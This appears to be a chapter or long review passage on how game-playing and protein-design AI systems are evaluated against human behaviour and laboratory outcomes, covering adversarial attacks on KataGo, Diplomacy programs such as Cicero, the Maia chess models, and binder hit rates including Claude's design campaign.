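People can use the attack too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

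KataGo is still a strong player in ordinary games. Its high win rate was accurate for the opponents it had met, but it had never faced one in self-play that used this attack. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an opponent to look for it. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the team knew, none had exploited the weakness. The team accepts that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

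### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

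Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the usual network combines information from neighbouring points. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

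| Repaired program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
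| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It plays as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

The first two repairs worked against attacks that KataGo had trained on. After the nine rounds, for example, it could beat all the earlier adversaries in the series with enough search. But it did not learn a general defence, and variations that look minor to a person could defeat it again. Human novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation.

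The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, and further training barely helped. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many KataGo could train on.

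The vision transformer result makes the usual network design an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake that all the copies share. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. None of the repairs they tested in their 2024 study removed the weakness.

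### Professionals after AlphaGo

Go professionals now study with programs they cannot beat in ordinary play. The professionals' results against one another cannot show whether this has made them better as a group, because every win for one is a loss for another.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. As in Regan's chess studies, they compared each move with the engine's best one, but measured the loss in percentage points of winning chance and subtracted it from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the score is 97. The average score changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then rose sharply.

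Professionals also started to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not previously seen in their records. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

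Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved only by memorising the programs' moves. The moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Professionals also replied better just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Memorisation may explain some of the improvement, but not all.

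The timing alone does not prove that studying with programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from South Korea, where Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the army, who had no access, did not. It reports another study in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with larger gains among younger players.

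The program used to grade professionals' moves is also from the same family as the programs they learn from, so a professional who copied one of KataGo's mistakes would score higher for it. The ring attack proves that KataGo does make mistakes. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human moves and those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017. This increase is consistent with people copying programs, but it doesn't show whether the copied moves are good.

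Beheim found a smaller effect on openings. In 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024, the arrival of strong programs changed the mix of opening moves only modestly and briefly. But the analysis concentrates on the first two moves, so professionals could have kept their usual openings and still played better and more originally later in the game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

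DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same self-play method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined its chess network and found many close matches with human chess concepts, although the network had never seen a human game. The match may not extend to everything a strong network uses. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

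Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They represented a concept as a list of weights v on the network's internal values z. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose (z⁺) with one that it rejected (z⁻), and found the v with the smallest total size for which

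v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines

The weights therefore identify something more present in the chosen line than in the rejected one. Reversing the inequality finds things AlphaZero avoids.

Most of the resulting concepts were of no use, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose the final version's move more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that the patterns in AlphaZero's games described better than the patterns in human games did.

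One of the surviving concepts involves a bishop move that looks pointless. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still stand better, whereas the sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

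Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give its standard error, which measures how much chance could shift the average, as 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be more than twice its standard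 error.

The study had no comparison group, so the grandmasters might have improved after seeing any set of difficult computer moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, but think this is less likely with players who already do so routinely. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and had only a few for each concept.

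The study counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured agreement with an expert, in this case a machine. AlphaZero is strong enough for its moves to be a sensible standard, but the study did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

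## Games where programs went back to copying people

Go and chess programs could ignore human play because they only had to beat their opponents. In other games, a program has to work with human partners or predict what a person will do. Programs trained without human games did badly at both, so researchers went back to human data. Human behaviour remains the standard in these games, even for a program that plays very well with copies of itself.

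### The coordination argument

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, which in a balanced game is breaking even. With enough computing power, self-play can in principle find this strategy, and an opponent's mistakes only improve the result. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that a real program may fall short of the guarantee, even though its training has the right goal.

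In games where players share a score, a program that expects perfect play isn't guaranteed to do well with a human partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the competitive one, the program picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it aims for the 8 points that two perfect players would share, and gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

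A partner doesn't even have to make a mistake. Suppose two players walk towards each other in a corridor, and both score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Program keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Program keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that, early in self-play, the program happens to keep left 60% of the time. Keeping left then succeeds in 60% of games and keeping right in 40%, so training pushes the program towards always keeping left. It ends with a perfect score when playing with its copies. If people all keep right, it scores 0 with them, and more self-play will not help because its games with copies have no failures to correct.

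If the rules change so that one player wins by matching and the other by differing, self-play should lead both to choose at random. A player who does so wins half the time whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent is a human with unfamiliar habits.

Real tasks involve many such conventions. If ten of them each had two equally good versions, a program that picked at random would match all ten human choices about once in 1,024 attempts. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

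### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test the argument. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The five kitchens are cramped or awkwardly laid out, so the cooks easily get in each other's way.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used them to train two imitation models. One was a practice partner for a reinforcement learning program, and the other stood in for a human in tests.

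Self-play programs scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in, often no better than a plain imitation model did. A program trained directly with the stand-in scored much higher with it, so the stand-in's clumsiness could not account for the whole drop. The program that had practised with the other imitation model came closer to that higher score than the self-play programs did.

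Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of program. The program that had practised with an imitation of human players beat the self-play program in three kitchens and roughly equalled it in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play programs. The analysis left out 41 games, many of which involved a person who mostly watched the program or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

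The failures resembled the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually acted as if traffic would flow in one particular direction, and kept colliding with the human player until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the programs used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one.

### Diplomacy without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts. Survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres would score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The scores always add up to 100%, so, as in chess, total gains always equal total losses. But with seven players, two can gain together at the expense of the rest, and the two-player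 guarantee no longer applies.

Allies also have to coordinate exactly, because everyone reveals their orders at the same moment and one unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to rely on shared habits.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. It scored 87% over 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy. They then trained DORA for the seven-player game, where equal players would average one seventh (14.3%), and tested it against SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. They also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and another program that began from human play and then improved through self-play.

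| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA cannot simply be a weak player, since SearchBot did terribly among six copies of it. The best evidence for the coordination argument is that the two DORA programs were trained by the same method, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This suggests that they had learned different conventions. A result in this game therefore depends heavily on who the other players are.

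### The human-distance penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two aims in one formula. The program first learns an imitation policy τ, which gives the probability that a human would make each move a. It then looks for a policy π that maximises

expected score − λ × Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum measures how far the program's policy is from human play. It is zero if the two are identical, and grows as the program favours moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The program maximises only its score when λ = 0 and purely imitates people when λ is very large.

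If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(score of a / λ). Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B has an expected score of 0.30 and A 0.20. The program plays B 23% of the time if λ is 0.1, 76% if λ is 0.03, and more than 99% if λ is 0.01.

In no-press Diplomacy, a program with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and also predicted human moves better. A penalty can raise the score because the program uses the same formula to predict the other players, and a plan will fail if it relies on replies people wouldn't make.

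A program that starts from human play still drifts away from human habits during self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept the penalty for departing from human play in place throughout self-play. They tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six humans. Its two versions had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error were about four percentage points. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is therefore clear, but the margins are too wide to show that it was better than the best humans.

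### Cicero

Full Diplomacy adds private negotiation, and self-play has no reason to arrive at English. In 2022 Meta's researchers presented Cicero, which combined the penalty with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it works:

1. An imitation model predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
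2. A planning program adjusts these predictions, since players also tend to choose moves that benefit them.
3. Cicero picks its own move by maximising expected score + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.
4. The language model writes messages that fit the planned moves, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or give too much away.

The weight in step 3 is small. A move that people would play one time in 10,000, like AlphaGo's move 37, loses 0.003 × 9.2, or about 0.03. Cicero would still play such a move if it added slightly more than 0.03 to the expected score, where an outright win counts as 1. Cicero used a larger λ to predict the other players, so it assumed they would follow human habits more closely than it did.

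Tying messages to plans also made the language model do more than imitate people. Diplomacy experts rated 37% of these messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% of those from a language model that was given neither the board state nor the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Meta's researchers emphasise that its score was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's own score, because the six of them share the remaining 74.2%. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result.

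Cicero's opponents did not know during the league games that one player was a program, so the results could not show whether people would be less willing to trust an ally they knew to be a machine. Turns also lasted only five minutes, which left little time to notice Cicero's occasional contradictions.

### Maia and the return of expert agreement

Diplomacy researchers went back to training programs on human data, but they still judged them by how well they scored. With the Maia chess models, researchers also went back to measuring how often a program's moves matched human ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced these models to predict the moves of ordinary players. Each model learned from games between players in one narrow rating band, such as 1100 to 1199.

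Maia is scored by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. This is like measuring expert agreement, except that most of the players are not experts. Maia's best result was just over 52%. The engines Stockfish and Leela play far better chess, but neither exceeded 46% at any human skill level tested. Each Maia model was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on.

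Later models use more information about the player. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate models with one that takes both players' ratings into account. Maia4All, from 2025, learns to predict a particular person from a small number of games. *Otter* (2026) uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock, since people follow plans and make different choices under pressure. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare several models on the same 884,049 positions from online games:

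| Model | Year | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

No model could predict moves with 100% accuracy, because players at the same level can choose different moves in the same position. If 60% choose one move and 40% choose another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Nobody knows how close 57.1% is to the highest possible accuracy.

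A model can also match many moves without playing at the right strength. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they copy, because averaging over many players removes each one's blunders, much as Goldberg's formulas removed the psychologists' inconsistency. This improvement is an error in a model meant to stand in for a weak player. The strongest Maia plays worse than the people it copies because it doesn't calculate ahead as they do.

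Adding search helps programs predict the moves of stronger players, so predicting very strong players evidently requires some of the calculation they do. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, search raised the strongest original Maia's accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% and helped the weaker models less. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3 with Stockfish's analysis and raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on online games by players rated above 3000.

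Monroe and colleagues also trained their network design on games that Leela had played against itself, which added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. That version suits a player who wants the best move, but a coach who wants to predict a pupil's mistakes needs Maia.

### Cooperation without human data

Human behaviour can be the standard for judging a program even if the program never trains on it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, attribute self-play's failure with human partners to programs adapting too closely to their training partners. They instead trained a program with many simulated partners, including half-trained ones that play badly.

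Training with varied simulated partners helps only if they cover what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, which takes extra steps. Simulated partners trained for the highest score all make onion soup, so a program trained with them disrupts the tomato cook's plan. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the convention learned through self-play suited only half of the situations where conventions mattered in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the program trained with several conventions beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner.

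Carroll and colleagues had suggested that practice in many different kitchens might also force programs to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They tested their program and five others with 73 people, in two kitchens their program had never trained in. Their program scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. None of the other five had trained on human games, so the study does not show that human data has become unnecessary.

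The researchers still had to test the program with people. The method may also work only where there are few enough conventions for varied practice to cover. Two cooks can pass each other in a few ways, for example, but programs that practiced only with each other would never learn English.

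## Protein design: from resemblance to nature to laboratory tests

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as speed up a chemical reaction or attach to another molecule. Structure prediction works out the shape from the sequence of amino acids, while protein design looks for a sequence that will produce a desired shape or perform a desired task.

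A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences, and evolution has explored only a tiny fraction of them, as Tatsumi-Koga and Koga note in *Protein engineering*. Researchers narrowed the search by imitation, first following designers' rules of thumb about what makes a chain fold and later training neural networks on natural sequences and structures. Protein designers copy nature only to get a protein that folds and works, whereas the Maia chess models were built to match people's moves.

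### Top7

Protein designers in the late 1980s placed water-repelling amino acids where the folded chain would face inwards and water-attracting ones where it would face outwards, and followed simple geometric rules. The resulting proteins usually drifted between loosely packed shapes. In 1997 Mayo and colleagues had a computer search for the arrangement with the lowest physical energy, and successfully redesigned an existing protein while keeping its natural shape.

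David Baker's group at the University of Washington removed that dependence in 2003 with Top7, the first designed protein with a fold not found in nature. The group used its program Rosetta, which also searches for low-energy sequences. There was no natural protein to compare Top7 with, so the test was whether the real molecule matched the design. *Octarellin VI* reports that they matched to within 1.2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.

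Top7 had no useful function. *Rosetta FunFolDes* describes most designed proteins of this kind as "functionless", because researchers made them to test the accuracy of their programs. According to *A Method for Assessing the Robustness of Protein Structures*, Top7 also passes through several intermediate shapes as it folds, whereas natural proteins fold almost all at once, which lowers the risk that half-folded chains will clump together. A protein can therefore match its design closely and still lack a property that evolution selects for.

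### Foldit and the CASP contest

Baker's group also drew on the skill of non-experts. Volunteers had lent their home computers to run Rosetta, and a screen saver showed the program folding a protein. In *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better themselves. This led to Foldit, an online game released in 2008 in which players pull and shake a protein into shape. *Ten simple rules to create a serious game* notes that the project also helped researchers develop new algorithms with players, so some of the players' strategies went back into software.

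Foldit later let players design proteins from a straight chain. They produced more than ten million models, and *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that the developers made 146 of the best in the laboratory. Of these, 56 (38%) folded properly. Researchers solved the structures of four, and all four closely matched the players' models. In a separate contest, trained crystallographers, students, Foldit players and automatic programs each built a structure from the same experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports that a team of players produced the most accurate one, although the contest covered only one protein.

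Structure prediction has a larger contest, CASP, which takes place every two years. Entrants predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Automated servers formed one group and human experts, who had more time and could correct a program's output, formed another. The gap between the groups showed roughly how much expert judgement added. In 2020, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became the first AI model to perform as well as laboratory experiments. Beating human predictors was then a poor measure of how good a program was. But CASP's organisers did not need a new measure, because they had always compared predictions with laboratory structures rather than with experts' predictions.

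### Native sequence recovery

Design has no published answer to compare with, so researchers made one. They take a natural protein, keep its backbone (the path the chain follows through space), delete the identities of the amino acids, and have a program fill them in. Native sequence recovery is the share of positions where the program's choice matches the natural one:

recovery = matching positions / all positions

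Sequence recovery, the percentage of positions where a design has the same amino acid as the natural protein, measures agreement with evolution much as other tests measure agreement with experts. It can rank designs wrongly. Suppose a natural protein has 100 amino acids. One design matches it at only 40 positions but uses suitable alternatives at the other 60, and folds into the same shape. Another matches at 99 positions but does not fold, because its one substitution puts an electrically charged amino acid in the water-repelling core. Recovery is 40% for the first design and 99% for the second. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, warn that a single substitution can block folding while barely changing recovery.

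They also point out that evolution mostly does not optimise proteins for stability, so a designer may have good reason to depart from the natural sequence. The surface leaves the most room for this, and their program matched the natural amino acid at only about 35% of positions there, compared with 90–95% deep in the core.

### ProteinMPNN against Rosetta

That program, ProteinMPNN, is a neural network that learned to recover natural sequences from their backbones. This is imitation learning, whereas Rosetta searches for low energy. Dauparas and colleagues compared the two on recovery, and then on ring-shaped assemblies of identical proteins that they made in bacteria:

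| Test | Rosetta | ProteinMPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Native sequence recovery on 402 backbones | 32.9% | 52.4% |
| Time to design 100 amino acids | 4.3 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Ring designs that dissolved in water | 40% | 88% |
| Ring designs with the right number of copies | 0% | 27.7% |

ProteinMPNN did better than Rosetta on both sequence recovery and the laboratory tests. The laboratory tests somewhat favoured ProteinMPNN, however, because the team was mainly trying to rescue designs that had already failed, and almost any new method will do better than one with no successes. In another test, the team reused backbones for tiny cages, some of which had already worked with Rosetta. ProteinMPNN produced 13 working cages from 76 sequences, about the same success rate as Rosetta, but it saved labour because the Rosetta designs had needed more than a week of correction by hand.

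Recovery became misleading when Dauparas and colleagues compared versions of ProteinMPNN, some of them trained on backbones blurred with random noise. More noise lowered recovery on natural backbones, yet a version trained with 0.3 Å of noise produced two to three times as many sequences that AlphaFold 2 predicted would fold very close to the intended shape. The team suspects that solving a structure leaves faint traces of the original amino acids in the coordinates. A program can score well by picking up those traces, but they don't help it design a sequence for a new backbone.

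### How RFdiffusion designs a binder

ProteinMPNN requires a backbone as input. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, describe a program that generates one. They took structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, and scrambled the position and orientation of each amino acid in up to 200 steps. They then trained a network to predict the original structure from the scrambled one, minimizing the average squared error.

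To design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, the process runs in reverse:

1. The designer supplies the target's structure and marks the places where the binder should attach.
2. The program starts with randomly placed amino acids.
3. The network predicts a finished structure. At first the prediction hardly looks like a protein.
4. The program moves each amino acid part of the way towards its predicted place and adds a little noise.
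5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, typically 200 times in all, while the range of possible structures narrows.
6. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences for the finished backbone, usually eight.

Although RFdiffusion learned by reconstructing known structures, its designs often have little overall similarity to them. One common natural fold is a barrel of eight strands surrounded by eight helices. RFdiffusion produced a barrel with 18 of each, and electron microscopy images were consistent with the design.

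### The filter and its circularity

Designers can generate far more candidates than they can afford to make, so they first check each one on a computer. A structure predictor, usually AlphaFold 2, receives the designed sequence and has to fold it back into the intended shape. For single proteins, Watson and colleagues required the predicted backbone to be within 2 Å of the design by this measure:

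r.m.s.d. = √(average squared distance between matching atoms)

If three atoms are 1, 1 and 3 Å from their intended places, the r.m.s.d. is √(11/3), or 1.9 Å, so the design passes. AlphaFold 2's estimate of its own error also had to be below 5 Å. For binders, the team looked at AlphaFold 2's confidence in its prediction of the interface between the two proteins.

Filtering designs with AlphaFold 2 helps. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes a trial of about 80,000 designs for four targets, some picked by the older physics-based filters and some by AlphaFold 2. Watson and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the new methods raise success rates.

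AlphaFold 2 learned from largely the same archive of natural proteins as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, so a filter based on it still partly measures resemblance to nature. It may reject a good design that is unlike anything in the archive. Laboratories rarely make rejected designs, so this error would usually go unnoticed. The filter may also pass a bad design if AlphaFold 2 and the generating program make the same mistake, much as copies of a Go program can share a blind spot in self-play.

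There is good evidence that protein designs can pass AlphaFold 2's check for the wrong reasons. Researchers working with Dauparas's team adjusted random sequences until AlphaFold 2 predicted a well-defined shape, then tried to make 150 of the proteins, but most would not dissolve. When ProteinMPNN generated new sequences for some of the same backbones, 73 of 96 proteins dissolved. The researchers had made AlphaFold 2's confidence their target, so this is another case of Goodhart's law.

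BindCraft, a widely used free program, designs binders by this kind of optimisation. It then uses ProteinMPNN or a variant to redesign the parts of the binder's surface away from the target. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes a further check, in which a second AlphaFold 2 model, trained without pairs of proteins, must predict the same attachment. This guards against mistakes peculiar to the first model, but the second model was also trained on natural proteins.

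Computed success rates also depend heavily on how strict a standard researchers use. *AlphaDesign* reports that 39.1% of its short binders succeeded by one common standard and 6% by a stricter one. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProtDBench*, built a shared set of tasks and criteria because such figures were hard to compare across studies. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026), which announced a new model in October, reported a five- to tenfold improvement in success on computational benchmarks. It said laboratory tests had gone well but gave no success rates, so the improvement in the laboratory could be quite different.

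### Laboratory hit rates

Dauparas and colleagues call experiments the "ultimate test" of a design method. For binders, the usual result is a hit rate, the share of the designs made that attach to their target. This is an outcome measure, although a limited one. Laboratories express the strength of attachment as K_D, the concentration at which half of the attachment sites are occupied:

share occupied = concentration / (concentration + K_D)

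A binder with a lower K_D binds more tightly. At a concentration of 10 micromolar (µM), a binder with a K_D of 10 µM occupies half of its target's binding sites, and one with a K_D of 10 nanomolar (nM), a thousand times lower, occupies 99.9%.

Watson and colleagues made 95 RFdiffusion designs for each of five targets. They counted a design as a hit if, at 10 µM, it gave at least half the maximum signal of a known binder, and 19% did. Their earlier Rosetta method had needed thousands of designs per target, and its success rate was roughly a hundred times lower. Much of the improvement came from filtering the designs with AlphaFold 2. They estimate that with this filter, the older designs would have succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time on these targets, or 2.6% on average. RFdiffusion itself therefore improved the success rate about sevenfold.

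Reported figures are higher for later systems. *The Application of Machine Learning on Antibody Discovery and Optimization* gives results for Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo. *BindCraft* (2024) gives results from its own tests, which covered 12 targets according to Tamarind Bio's *Generate De Novo Binders*. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* introduced Chai-2 in 2025, and *BoltzGen* appeared that year too. Biohub tested designs made with its ESMFold2 model, and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes the largest test campaign.

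| System | What the developers tested | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProteo | Small binders | 9–88% of designs, depending on the target |
| BindCraft | Small binders, 12 targets | 10–100% of designs, depending on the target |
| Chai-2 | Antibodies, 20 designs for each of 52 targets | 16% of designs; at least one hit for 50% of targets |
| Chai-2 | Small binders | 68% of designs |
| BoltzGen | Small binders, 9 unfamiliar targets, up to 15 designs each | A nanomolar binder for 66% of targets |
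| ESMFold2 | Small binders | 36–88% of designs |
| ESMFold2 | Antibody formats | 15–29% of designs |
| Proteina-Complexa | Over 1 million candidates, 133 targets | Up to 63.5% of designs |

The table can't be used to rank these systems because their success rates measure different things. BoltzGen's 66% is the share of targets with at least one hit, while Chai-2's 68% is the share of designs that bound. If every design had the same chance p of binding, 15 designs would produce at least one hit with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, which equals 66% when p is only about 7%.

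Some targets are far easier than others. If Chai-2's 16% hit rate had applied equally to every target, testing 20 designs per target would have produced at least one hit for 97% of targets. The actual figure was 50%, so the hits must have been concentrated on the easier half. A developer could report a very different rate for the same system by choosing different targets. The rate also depends on the type of protein, as the two rows for ESMFold2 show.

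Direct comparisons avoid some of these problems. *Latent-X* (2025) reports higher hit rates than AlphaProteo and RFdiffusion under identical conditions, though its developers ran the comparison. Independent use can also reveal a program's limits. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used BindCraft without modification to design shorter chains than it was built for. This worked for MDM2, a cancer-related protein, and for one site on another protein, but no design for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair, a target of cancer drugs, bound detectably.

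### Claude's campaigns and the open competitions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in enough detail to show how much a hit rate depends on definitions. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave the company's language models a written protocol of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of it was scientific guidance on what an expert designer knows, so designers' rules of thumb were in use again, now as instructions for operating tools such as RFdiffusion. The models chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran the tools and ranked 30 designs per target without human help. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs.

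Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10–15% as typical today. But the rate falls quickly if a hit has to be a tight binder:

| Definition of a hit | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed binding | 354 | 27% |
| K_D below 100 nM | 194 | 15% |
| K_D below 10 nM | 90 | 7% |
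| K_D below 1 nM | 42 | 3% |

Adaptyv sorted designs into binders and non-binders, while Twist reported a binding strength only where its data supported one. The two laboratories agreed on whether a design had bound for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured (kappa 0.71). Shanehsazzadeh combined the two laboratories' results by a fixed rule, but wrote the rule after both had reported.

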